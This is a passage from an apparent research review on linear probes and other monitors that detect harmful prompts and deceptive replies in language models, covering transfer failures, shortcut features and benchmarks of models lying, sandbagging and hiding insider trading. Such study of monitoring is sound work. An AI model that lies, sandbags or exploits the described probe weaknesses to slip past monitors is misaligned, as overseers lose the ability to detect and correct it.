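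The third comparison is with the model's own answer when someone asks about its conduct. For this self-report baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compute

self-report score = log p(No) − log p(Yes),

where "No" admits the lie and "Yes" denies it. A model can deny every lie and still give itself away. If it puts a probability of 0.9 on "Yes" and 0.1 on "No", the score is −2.2. If it puts 0.6 on "Yes" and 0.4 on "No", the score is −0.4, so the second reply ranks as more suspicious even though "Yes" is the likelier answer in both cases.

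The self-report baseline can be hard to beat. Across eight model organisms with hidden goals, it had a median AUROC of 0.913, while one of the best probes had 0.908. On sabotage by coding agents, however, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probes caught more of the harmful steps than self-report did.

Few studies compare probes with all three of word counts, text monitors and self-report. McKenzie and colleagues used word counts and text monitors, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used text monitors and self-report. Cooney and colleagues used a text monitor and a classifier that resembles self-report but relies on the model's yes-or-no probabilities for 50 questions unrelated to the lie. Natarajan and colleagues, like von Klinski and colleagues, mainly compared probes with other probes. For harmful requests, comparisons with word counts and text monitors are enough, because the model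 has no misconduct of its own to report.

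## Do harmfulness probes recognize harm in unfamiliar prompts?

Harmfulness probes often fail on unfamiliar prompts, and their training data explain much of the failure. A probe trained on one harmful and one harmless collection can miss nearly every harmful prompt from another source. Probes trained on many collections do much better, but they still miss more than half of plain harmful requests if the training data contain only other kinds of attack. The few researchers who have compared probes with word counts on new data found that probes did better, though sometimes only slightly.

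### One harmful collection and one harmless one

Wang and colleagues tested probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the last layer's activations at each prompt's last token. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful prompts came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They used at most 500 prompts from each collection. Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

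The probes then classified prompts from three new collections: harmless ones from Dolly, and harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows three of the seven models. The last three columns give the percentage of prompts the probe flagged, so a good probe would have a low number for Dolly and high numbers for the other two.

| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy in distribution | Dolly flagged | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
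|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

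No probe on any of the seven models detected more than 30.5% of HarmBench prompts or 43.4% of AdvBench prompts. Larger models didn't help. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, the probe on Llama 3.1 70B detected 13.0% of HarmBench prompts, less than half the share detected by the probe on the 8B model.

The worst case was the Gemma 3 27B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful set, which caught none of the HarmBench prompts but flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts. A different threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to catch a single HarmBench prompt would also flag more than 10% of the Dolly prompts. On six of the seven models, the probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged Dolly prompts more often than HarmBench prompts.

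The form of the prompts probably explains this reversal. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca contains mostly commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy." A probe can separate the two almost perfectly by distinguishing questions from commands. Such a probe would miss most of AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts are mainly commands, and flag some of the many questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues didn't test this cue, but their other experiments show that form matters a great deal.

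Changing the layer made little difference. Probes on the middle layer caught between 31.7% and 46.0% of AdvBench prompts on three models, about the same as probes on the last layer. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the probed models to classify the prompts themselves, each labelled at least 96.5% of HarmBench and 99.2% of AdvBench correctly.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

To separate form from content, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread." They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and harmless prompts from Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on the rewritten prompts. The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful.

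GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewritten prompts to change their form while keeping their harmless meaning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca labelled 96.0% of the paraphrases correctly, compared with 20.6% of the rewritten prompts. Across three models and two collections, accuracy on the paraphrases ranged from 82.7% to 100%. The paraphrases may have happened to resemble Alpaca, but that would also mean the probes respond to form.

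The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that includes innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes rely on trigger words as well as form. The evidence for trigger words is weaker, because many XSTest prompts are short how-to questions, a form that is also common among harmful prompts. Comparing these prompts with similar questions that lack alarming words would show how many false alarms the words cause, but Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

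*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect of vocabulary. Its probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed. It presents this as evidence that probes act as keyword counters. But a score that far below 0.5 means the probe still separated the two groups but ranked them in the wrong order, like the speech detectors whose scores needed reversing. Removing words can also remove the harm, since a request for bomb-making instructions may not be harmful without the word "bomb."

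Wang and colleagues' experiments show that probes rely on a prompt's form when form distinguishes the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. Every probe was trained on one harmful collection and one harmless collection that differed in form, so nothing in the training data discouraged it from relying on form. Wang and colleagues call the learning of superficial patterns "inherent to the probing paradigm," partly because logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewritten prompts. That conclusion is too broad because they didn't test probes trained on harmful and harmless prompts that share the same form.

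### Do word counts transfer any worse?

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how likely each word or short phrase is to appear in a harmful prompt and combine those estimates. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and more than 95% accurate on most pairs of collections. A classifier can therefore nearly solve the in-distribution task using vocabulary alone, so the probes' high scores on that task are not evidence that they recognize harm.

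But Wang and colleagues tested naive Bayes only on prompts from the training collections, so their results can't show whether probes transfer better or worse than word counts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes their study as showing that word counts failed on new data too, which they didn't test.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* does compare its probes with a text-only classifier. It trains the probes on XSTest, in which 250 harmless prompts use the same alarming words as 200 harmful ones. For example, the harmful counterpart of the Python question asks how to kill a person. The text-only classifier was logistic regression on short sequences of characters, which worked better as inputs than whole words.

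The experiment tested both methods on types of XSTest prompt left out of training. It then tested them on OR-Bench, a dataset by other researchers that contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The table shows AUROC.

| Classifier | XSTest, unseen types | OR-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
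| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

Every probe beat the text-only classifier on both tests, so activations contain more useful information than the surface of the text. The advantage was at least 0.15 on XSTest but only 0.03 on OR-Bench for Llama 3.1 8B, where the uncertainty intervals overlap. The small training set probably favored the probes, because a text classifier has to learn what each word implies from 450 prompts, while a language model has already learned what words mean in pretraining. That is a benefit of pretraining, but a text classifier trained on more examples might narrow the gap.

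The probes would also be hard to use as filters. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the false alarms came mainly from sensitive subjects. A threshold that caught 90% of harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

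*Structured but Silent* (2026) found a larger advantage for probes on a different task, predicting which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79.1% of the time, while classifiers using short phrases or the text encoder E5 were right about 62% of the time. E5 is also pretrained, so pretraining alone didn't guarantee good features for this task. The result suggests that activations can capture more than vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they capture harm.

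### Training on varied pairs

McKenzie and colleagues designed the training data for their high-stakes probes to make shortcuts less useful. They had GPT-4o generate the examples in three steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low stakes, that shared a subject and the kind of people involved. In one pair, a teacher and students discover that a chemical plant is illegally polluting the sea, while another class loses interest in its composting project.
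2. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two messages that someone in those situations might send. The two had to be as similar as the situations allowed, with the same tone, language, style and approximate length.
3. The researchers removed ambiguous examples and those with words that gave the answer away, such as "trivial."

The resulting dataset had 8,000 examples in English, French, German and Hindi. They were about 20 to 200 words long and ranged from polite requests to angry complaints. Both classes had the same mix of languages, lengths and styles, so a probe could learn little from these features alone. Vocabulary still helped distinguish the classes, since a classifier based on how often each word appeared was 88.9% accurate on the training data.

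The tests used six existing datasets, which GPT-4o labelled in the same way. The researchers had used parts of four of them during development but held out Aya Redteaming and Mental Health entirely. They compared the probes with text monitors, some prompted with instructions and others fine-tuned on the same 8,000 examples.

| Test set | Content | Examples | Average tokens | How the probes did |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
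| Anthropic HH-RLHF | chats that include harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | AUROC 0.95 |
| Aya Redteaming | prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 1,513 | 23 | AUROC 0.90, ahead of every monitor except Llama 3.3 70B |
| ToolACE | synthetic conversations with tool use | 734 | 804 | similar to the monitors overall, with many missed cases |
| MT Samples | medical reports | 604 | 785 | similar to the monitors, with the best recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
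| Mental Health | social media posts | 540 | 170 | behind nearly every monitor |
| MTS Dialog | conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | similar to the monitors |

The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic examples. Since it scored 0.95 on HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, its scores on the other four must average about 0.91.

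The word-count classifier that did much worse than the probe was tested on the same six datasets. This is the out-of-distribution comparison that Wang and colleagues lacked, although removing revealing words may have favored the probe.

The probe performed about as well as medium-sized text monitors with far less computation. If the model's activations are already available, the probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly a millionth of the 16 billion or so needed by a monitor with 8 billion parameters. The largest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, ranked conversations better, but the size of its lead is unclear because McKenzie and colleagues give its mean AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best monitor caught 55%.

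The probes did worse on Mental Health and ToolACE, and their training data lacked the subjects of both datasets, psychological harm and tool use. On Mental Health, which consists of social media posts about psychological problems, the probes flagged many short, harmless remarks such as "What's the schedule?" On ToolACE, they missed many high-stakes cases. McKenzie and colleagues attribute these misses to stakes that depend on the setting, as when a financial company's agent gives a stock price that someone will trade on. The gaps in the training data may also have contributed, in which case the probes' average score overstates how general-purpose they are.

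Hand-written prompts showed that the probe still relied on some shortcuts. Ethical language could mislead it, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering." The probe's score also dropped when a request for instructions on harassing people followed a request for a holiday itinerary in Barcelona.

Adding 32 labelled examples from the intended setting considerably improved the probe's performance, and with enough of them the probe outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B monitor. The researchers didn't give the monitors the same extra training, so this doesn't show that probes learn more from such examples than monitors do.

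### How much of the difference comes from the training data?

The two studies differ in more than the design of their training data. McKenzie and colleagues' probes detect high stakes, whereas Wang and colleagues' detect harmful intent. A medical report about a serious illness is high-stakes even though nobody has done anything wrong, and its subject alone is a strong clue that the stakes are high. McKenzie and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label both their training and test examples and discarded borderline cases from both, while Wang and colleagues used datasets that different researchers had assembled. Finally, Wang and colleagues used only the last token, the pooling method that did worst in McKenzie and colleagues' tests.

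The studies also use different metrics. McKenzie and colleagues report AUROC, while Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold. McKenzie and colleagues' probes mostly underestimated the stakes on new data, so they would have looked worse if measured by accuracy at a fixed threshold.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is more comparable to Wang and colleagues' study. Fomin collected 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious ones included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model, sometimes placed in an email or other data it processes. Fomin trained a linear probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Like Wang and colleagues, he tested Llama 3.1 8B and used a single token from the last layer. The table shows the percentage of prompts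 that each study's probes flagged.

| Training data | AdvBench flagged | HarmBench flagged | Dolly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | 15.2 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval (Wang and colleagues) | 41.7 | 29.0 | 14.0 |
| All Fomin's datasets except the one tested | 90.8 | 42.8 | 0.4 |

Recall rose on both harmful collections, and false alarms on Dolly almost disappeared. The studies also differ in classifier type and probably in prompt formatting, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large improvement. More varied training data are the most plausible cause, but Fomin also used roughly 100 times as many prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from variety rather than quantity. The harmless datasets also share some prompts, which may help to explain the low number of false alarms on Dolly.

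Probes trained on a larger and more varied set of prompts still do worse on unfamiliar datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin tested on datasets left out of training. The drop was about the same for Gemma 3 27B and larger for two smaller Qwen models, whose AUROC fell to 0.845 and 0.829. Seven standard methods for reducing a classifier's dependence on its training sources did little to close the gap on the models where Fomin tried them. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

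AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, so leaving out only one of them from training doesn't test whether a probe is general-purpose. When Fomin left out both, the share of harmful requests caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Much of the good result on AdvBench had therefore depended on similar requests in HarmBench.

Detection of other kinds of attack depended less on similar training examples. Accuracy on three datasets of injections hidden in emails and other data fell only from 62.3% to 61.6% when Fomin left all three out of the training data. Probes can evidently detect some attacks of an unfamiliar kind, but they miss a large share.

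Results also varied unpredictably with the model and the token at which the probe was applied. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of an agent's tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Moving the Llama probe from the end of the user's message to the last token before the reply raised its recall on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0%, but lowered its recall on a set of email injections from 71.4% to 29.1%. A developer therefore can't assume that a token chosen on one dataset will suit another.

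David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved transfer by adding an instruction after each input that told the language model to begin its reply by classifying the input as "malicious" or "benign." They gave the probe the activations from the end of that instruction. They again left out one dataset at a time, from a collection of 13. Average AUROC rose by 0.038 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.032 on Gemma 4 12B, but by only 0.006 on Qwen3.5 9B, where the average was already high.

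Adding the instruction raised AUROC on HarmBench from about 0.81 to 0.91 for the Llama model. The probe ranked HarmBench prompts fairly well even without the instruction, so the low recall in Fomin's earlier test was probably due in part to a badly placed threshold. Most combinations of instruction and pooling method also improved, so the benefit was not limited to probes on a single token.

Telling the model to classify the input as "A" or "B," without explaining the letters, improved the average ranking about as much as naming the real categories. The gain therefore doesn't seem to come from telling the model to look for malicious content. Unrelated text of similar length had almost no effect on Llama but helped somewhat on Gemma. David and Fomin suggest that asking the model to classify makes its activations for malicious prompts from different datasets more alike. Transfer improved most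 clearly on Gemma, where a probe's AUROC on sources left out of training rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

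## Do deception probes detect kinds of deception they were not trained on?

Some probes detect kinds of deception they were not trained on, but not reliably. A probe trained only on unfinished statements of fact caught most of the lies that Llama 3.3 70B told in role-play, and it also detected concealed insider trading. Similar probes do little better than chance on several other kinds of lie, and on some they score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Matching the training prompts to the kind of lie seems to help, but the largest reported gains come from choosing the prompts after seeing the test results.

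### From unfinished facts to insider trading

The instructed-pair method described earlier comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a logistic regression on layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on much richer situations. In the role-play tests, the system prompt gives the model a character with a reason to lie, and a user then asks about what the character would want to hide. In the insider-trading tests, the model plays a stock trader who acts on an illegal tip and conceals this from a manager. In the sandbagging tests, the model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation of its abilities.

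The probe was very good at ranking deceptive replies above honest ones. Bajwa and Poesio report an AUROC of 0.964 on role-play, and Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on insider trading and sandbagging. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

In a replication, Cooney and colleagues found that that recall figure was too high. The released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens from all the ordinary replies, although the probe judges a reply by its average token score. Long replies contribute more tokens than short ones, so if 1% of tokens exceed the threshold, it doesn't follow that 1% of replies do. With the threshold set on whole replies, recall on role-play fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROC.

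The 1% false-positive rate is also weak evidence of how often the probe flags honest replies in situations that invite lying, because it was measured on ordinary replies that had nothing to do with deception. Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest text, and that later tests found such probes flagging fiction and harmless role-play. People often ask chatbots for fiction, so these false alarms could easily outnumber real detections.

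### Weaker transfer on smaller models

Bajwa and Poesio trained instructed-pair probes on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Their best result was an AUROC of 0.992 on AI Liar, a set of 54 examples, but only 0.706 on role-play. In AI Liar, as in the training pairs, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer word for word, and only the system prompt makes it a lie. In role-play, the prompt stays the same and the answer changes. The small model's probes may therefore have learned to recognize a deceptive setting more than a deceptive answer. The 70B result suggests that the same training method can work better on a larger model, and Bajwa and Poesio consider size the most likely reason for the gap, though they tested only one model.

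Training on richer lies doesn't guarantee better transfer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a probe on role-play lies and tested it on the other two situations. It split insider trading into the trader's report to the manager and the trader's answer when asked directly about the tip.

| Model | Training data | Test data | AUROC |
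|---|---|---|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | instructed pairs | role-play | 0.964 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | instructed pairs | role-play | 0.706 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | role-play | insider trading, direct question | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | role-play | insider trading, report | 0.706 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | role-play | sandbagging | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B | instructed pairs | sandbagging | 0.518 |

The last row comes from Natarajan and colleagues, who used the default prompts that had worked on the 70B model. A developer can't assume that a method tested on one model will work on another.

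Probes transfer between topics much more easily than between kinds of lie. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using lies about geography. The probe then separated lies from honest answers perfectly in science and history. But the experiment used only 12 facts per subject, and all the lies followed the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. A convincing test has to vary how and why the model lies, as well as the topic.

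### Seven kinds of lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* for this purpose. It has seven settings and uses lies by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

| Setting | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | states a falsehood because the prompt tells it to lie |
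| Insider trading | hides that it traded on an illegal tip |
| Convincing game | tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human |
| Harm-pressure choice | picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question that it can answer correctly |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer |
| Gender secret | denies knowing the user's gender after fine-tuning to act on a belief about it |
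| Soft trigger | does badly on yes-or-no questions after fine-tuning to do so when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase |

Cooney and colleagues report that instructed-pair probes did little better than chance in many of these settings. The probes do best when the prompt openly asks for a lie. Natarajan and colleagues' default probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on the convincing game.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of the settings using Mistral Small 3.1 24B. They trained the probes on the benchmark's training examples plus fabricated lies from DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 examples. The table shows AUROC for logistic regression at two depths in the network.

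| Setting | 20% of the way through | 66% of the way through |
|---|---:|---:|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 |

More complex classifiers didn't solve the problem. One that also used products of pairs of features averaged 0.42 over the table's eight conditions, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

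#### Why the knowledge reports come out backwards

The probe's AUROC was 0.13, which means it scored the honest reply as more deceptive about 87% of the time. Kretschmar and colleagues got almost the same result, 0.12, with a different probe on Llama 3.3 70B, so the result isn't specific to Mistral. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way from a direct fabrication.

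The backwards ranking may have a simpler explanation in how the replies are labeled. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply in this setting is a lie if the model denies knowledge it has, and honest if the model admits such knowledge or denies knowledge it was never shown to have. Every lie is therefore a denial, while many honest replies are admissions. A denial of dangerous knowledge resembles a well-behaved assistant's refusal, and an admission resembles willingness to help with something harmful. A probe that gives denials low deception scores and admissions high ones will rank the replies backwards, even if it doesn't represent lies in any special way. The paper removes this cue by comparing false denials only with true ones.

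#### Other failures

The gender-secret models learned their secret through fine-tuning, which could have changed the activations that a probe relies on. Cooney and colleagues checked this by putting the secret in Qwen 3.5 27B's system prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. The instructed-pair probe still averaged 50% accuracy over lies and honest replies, which is chance. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.91 on more ordinary prompted lies. Their probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" averaged 85% accuracy. The failure therefore doesn't require fine-tuning, and training the probe differently largely avoids it.

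Errors in the benchmark may partly explain the poor results on harm-pressure choice. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety restrictions to check the answers that the benchmark counts as correct. The model's answers differed from the benchmark's in 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If the model's answers are right, many of the examples labelled lies are actually honest, and detectors shouldn't be expected to flag them.

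### Does the type of lie in the training data matter?

Moustafa and colleagues also varied the type of lie they added from DolusChat. They trained separate probes with fabrications, with omissions, with exaggerations, with a mixture of all three, and with no added lies. A fabrication invents something false, an omission leaves out something important, and an exaggeration overstates the truth.

No type of added lie worked best on every test. At the earlier layer, exaggerations helped most on the convincing game, fabrications on harm-pressure choice and omissions on the knowledge reports, while adding no lies worked best on gender secret. At the later layer, fabrications were best on the convincing game and omissions on both harm-pressure settings. The most helpful training lies matched the test lies loosely at best. It makes sense that training on omissions would help to catch a model that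 withholds knowledge, but omissions also worked best at the later layer for harm-pressure choice, where the model gives a wrong answer rather than withholding one.

The mixture was never the best option, and at the earlier layer it had the lowest average. This seems to conflict with the results for harmful prompts, where more varied training data went with much better transfer. But each probe was trained on only 1,000 DolusChat examples, so the mixture had about a third as many examples of each type as the single-type training sets, and a larger mixture might do better. Moustafa and colleagues also didn't test whether the differences could be due to chance.

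### Lies under pressure: the MASK dataset

An instruction to lie is an artificial reason for lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, collected 1,500 examples in which honesty conflicts with another goal, such as protecting an employer's reputation. Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has three steps:

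1. Give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to misstate the proposition.
2. Ask it about the same proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, ask two further indirect questions to check that its answers fit together.
3. Have a language model extract the position taken in each reply, and count a lie if the reply under pressure contradicts a consistent belief.

Evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs don't count as lies. A model that repeats a false claim it believes is also considered honest, which separates lying from being wrong. Models from early 2025 lied often in these situations, from 26.6% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. On a sample of 150 examples, the automatic labels agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

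MASK has six types of example. In "known facts", the model has to misstate something it learned in training. In "doubling down", it has to repeat a falsehood it has already told. In others, it has to write disinformation or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Smith and colleagues question whether some scenarios amount to strategic deception, because the model may simply be playing the part it was given.

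### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues used five types of MASK example, along with three sets from *Liars' Bench* or similar work, AI Liar and sandbagging, to find out what makes a deception probe transfer. They first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. An analysis of variance then divided the differences in AUROC among these four choices. For system prompts, the share is

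Σ_p n_p (ȳ_p − ȳ)² / Σ_i (y_i − ȳ)²

where y_i is the AUROC of probe i, ȳ_p is the average for the n_p probes trained with prompt pair p, and ȳ is the average for all probes. The share would be 1 if the prompts alone fixed a probe's performance, and 0 if every prompt pair had the same average.

The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%, which left 23.6% unexplained. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each choice varied. The team tested only layers 20, 25 and 31 but wrote dozens of prompt pairs, so the analysis doesn't show that layers are unimportant in general. The small share for the facts fits the result from *Rift*.

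Sixteen of the prompt pairs targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. For each test set, Natarajan and colleagues compared the default probe with the best probe from these sixteen pairs, and reported AUROCs.

| Test set | Default probe | Best of the sixteen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
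| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

They also chose a single probe to use everywhere, based on held-out examples from three of the sets. It averaged 0.721, only 0.032 above the default.

The mean of 0.797 is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each set after seeing how the probes scored on it. Part of the average gain of 0.108 is therefore due to chance. If sixteen equally good probes had independent errors, picking the highest scorer on a set of about 200 examples would add roughly 0.06 to the AUROC. The errors are correlated, so the true effect is smaller.

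Luck can't explain the improvement on MASK known facts, where the best probe used a prompt about giving the convenient answer even if it is inaccurate. But the default probe's 0.374 is below chance, and reversing its scores would have given 0.626, so most of the improvement comes from ranking lies and honest replies in the right order. The best probe is still too weak to rely on.

Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which may explain why it gets the order wrong. In one example, the system prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about overt lies did not. The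 flat-earther tests of von Klinski and colleagues, described earlier, are consistent with this explanation.

### Should each threat have its own probe?

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them most, train a probe for each, and stop looking for a universal detector. This advice works only if developers can pick a suitable probe in advance, which the researchers tested in two ways.

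The first test used a new dataset for each of the sixteen kinds of deception, with different wording from the training prompts. The probe for the matching kind beat the default probe on 12 of the 16 datasets. It ranked among the three best on 8, compared with the 3 expected on average from a random ranking. This is evidence that matching the probe to the kind of deception helps, although the test was favorable because the model had again been instructed to practice the kind of deception in question. Many probes also did well on several of these datasets regardless of which kind they targeted.

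For the second test, they split each of the original datasets in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all sixteen on the other. The chosen probe ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On MASK known facts, they chose the same probe in nine of ten random splits. On doubling down, the rankings in the two halves had little in common. A developer with labelled examples of the target behavior can therefore often choose a good probe, but could also train on those examples directly. A developer facing a new threat has no such examples to use for either purpose.

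Probes for similar kinds of deception can also score replies very differently. Natarajan and colleagues grouped the sixteen probes by how similarly they scored the same replies. Six formed one tight cluster, including those for evasion, exaggeration, white lies and forgery. The "counterfeit" probe was not grouped with any other, although its prompt is close in meaning to the forgery prompt. The forgery prompt asks the model to fabricate details or evidence, and the counterfeit prompt asks it to make up sources or evidence. If prompts with nearly the same meaning produce very different probes, a developer can't choose among them by meaning alone.

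Using many probes at once, which Natarajan and colleagues also suggest, would increase false alarms. If sixteen probes each flagged 1% of honest replies independently, together they would flag about 15%. The total would be lower if the probes tended to flag the same replies, but the developer would still have to raise the thresholds to limit false alarms, and each probe would then miss more lies.

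The advice would be much harder to defend if probes chosen in advance did no better than the default on realistic lies that nobody instructed the model to tell, or if a single probe did as well as the best matched probe on every kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues tried to improve a single probe by training it on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data. Its accuracy, averaged over lies and honest replies, improved on ten models and got worse on nineteen, and the median across models fell from 84% to 81%. That is a setback for the single detector, but it doesn't show that matching works, because Cooney and colleagues didn't match probes to particular kinds of lie.

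## When a probe fails to transfer, is the signal missing from the activations?

In most cases researchers have checked, the activations do contain the signal. When a deception probe fails on a new dataset, a second probe trained on that dataset often succeeds with the same activations, so the first probe must have relied on something that didn't carry over. Developers may therefore be able to solve the problem with different training data. But these results don't show that the model has a single deception feature that the right probe could use everywhere.

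### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations contain only two features. They are independent, and each has a variance of 1 within both honest and deceptive replies. The first is a real sign of deception and averages 1 point higher in deceptive replies. The second is a shortcut, such as a trace of the system prompt's wording, and averages 3 points higher in the training set's deceptive replies.

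A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ gives deceptive replies an average score that is w₁ + 3w₂ higher than that of honest ones. Within each class, the scores have a standard deviation of √(w₁² + w₂²). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

s = (w₁ + 3w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

AUROC is the probability that a random deceptive reply's score minus a random honest one's is positive. This difference has an average of w₁ + 3w₂. Its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single score, because the variances of the two scores add up. If the scores follow bell curves, then

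AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use this textbook formula together with the rule for the best weights, w = Σ⁻¹δ. Here δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance within the classes. In the example, Σ is the identity matrix, so the best weights are simply δ, or (1, 3). They give s = 10/√10 = √10 and an AUROC of Φ(√10/√2) ≈ 0.99.

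The table shows what happens to this probe when the shortcut changes and the real feature stays the same.

| Data | Shortcut's difference | Difference in average score | s | AUROC | AUROC of the real feature alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training set | 3 | 1 + 3·3 = 10 | 3.16 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Shortcut disappears | 0 | 1 + 3·0 = 1 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Shortcut reverses | −1 | 1 − 3·1 = −2 | −0.63 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

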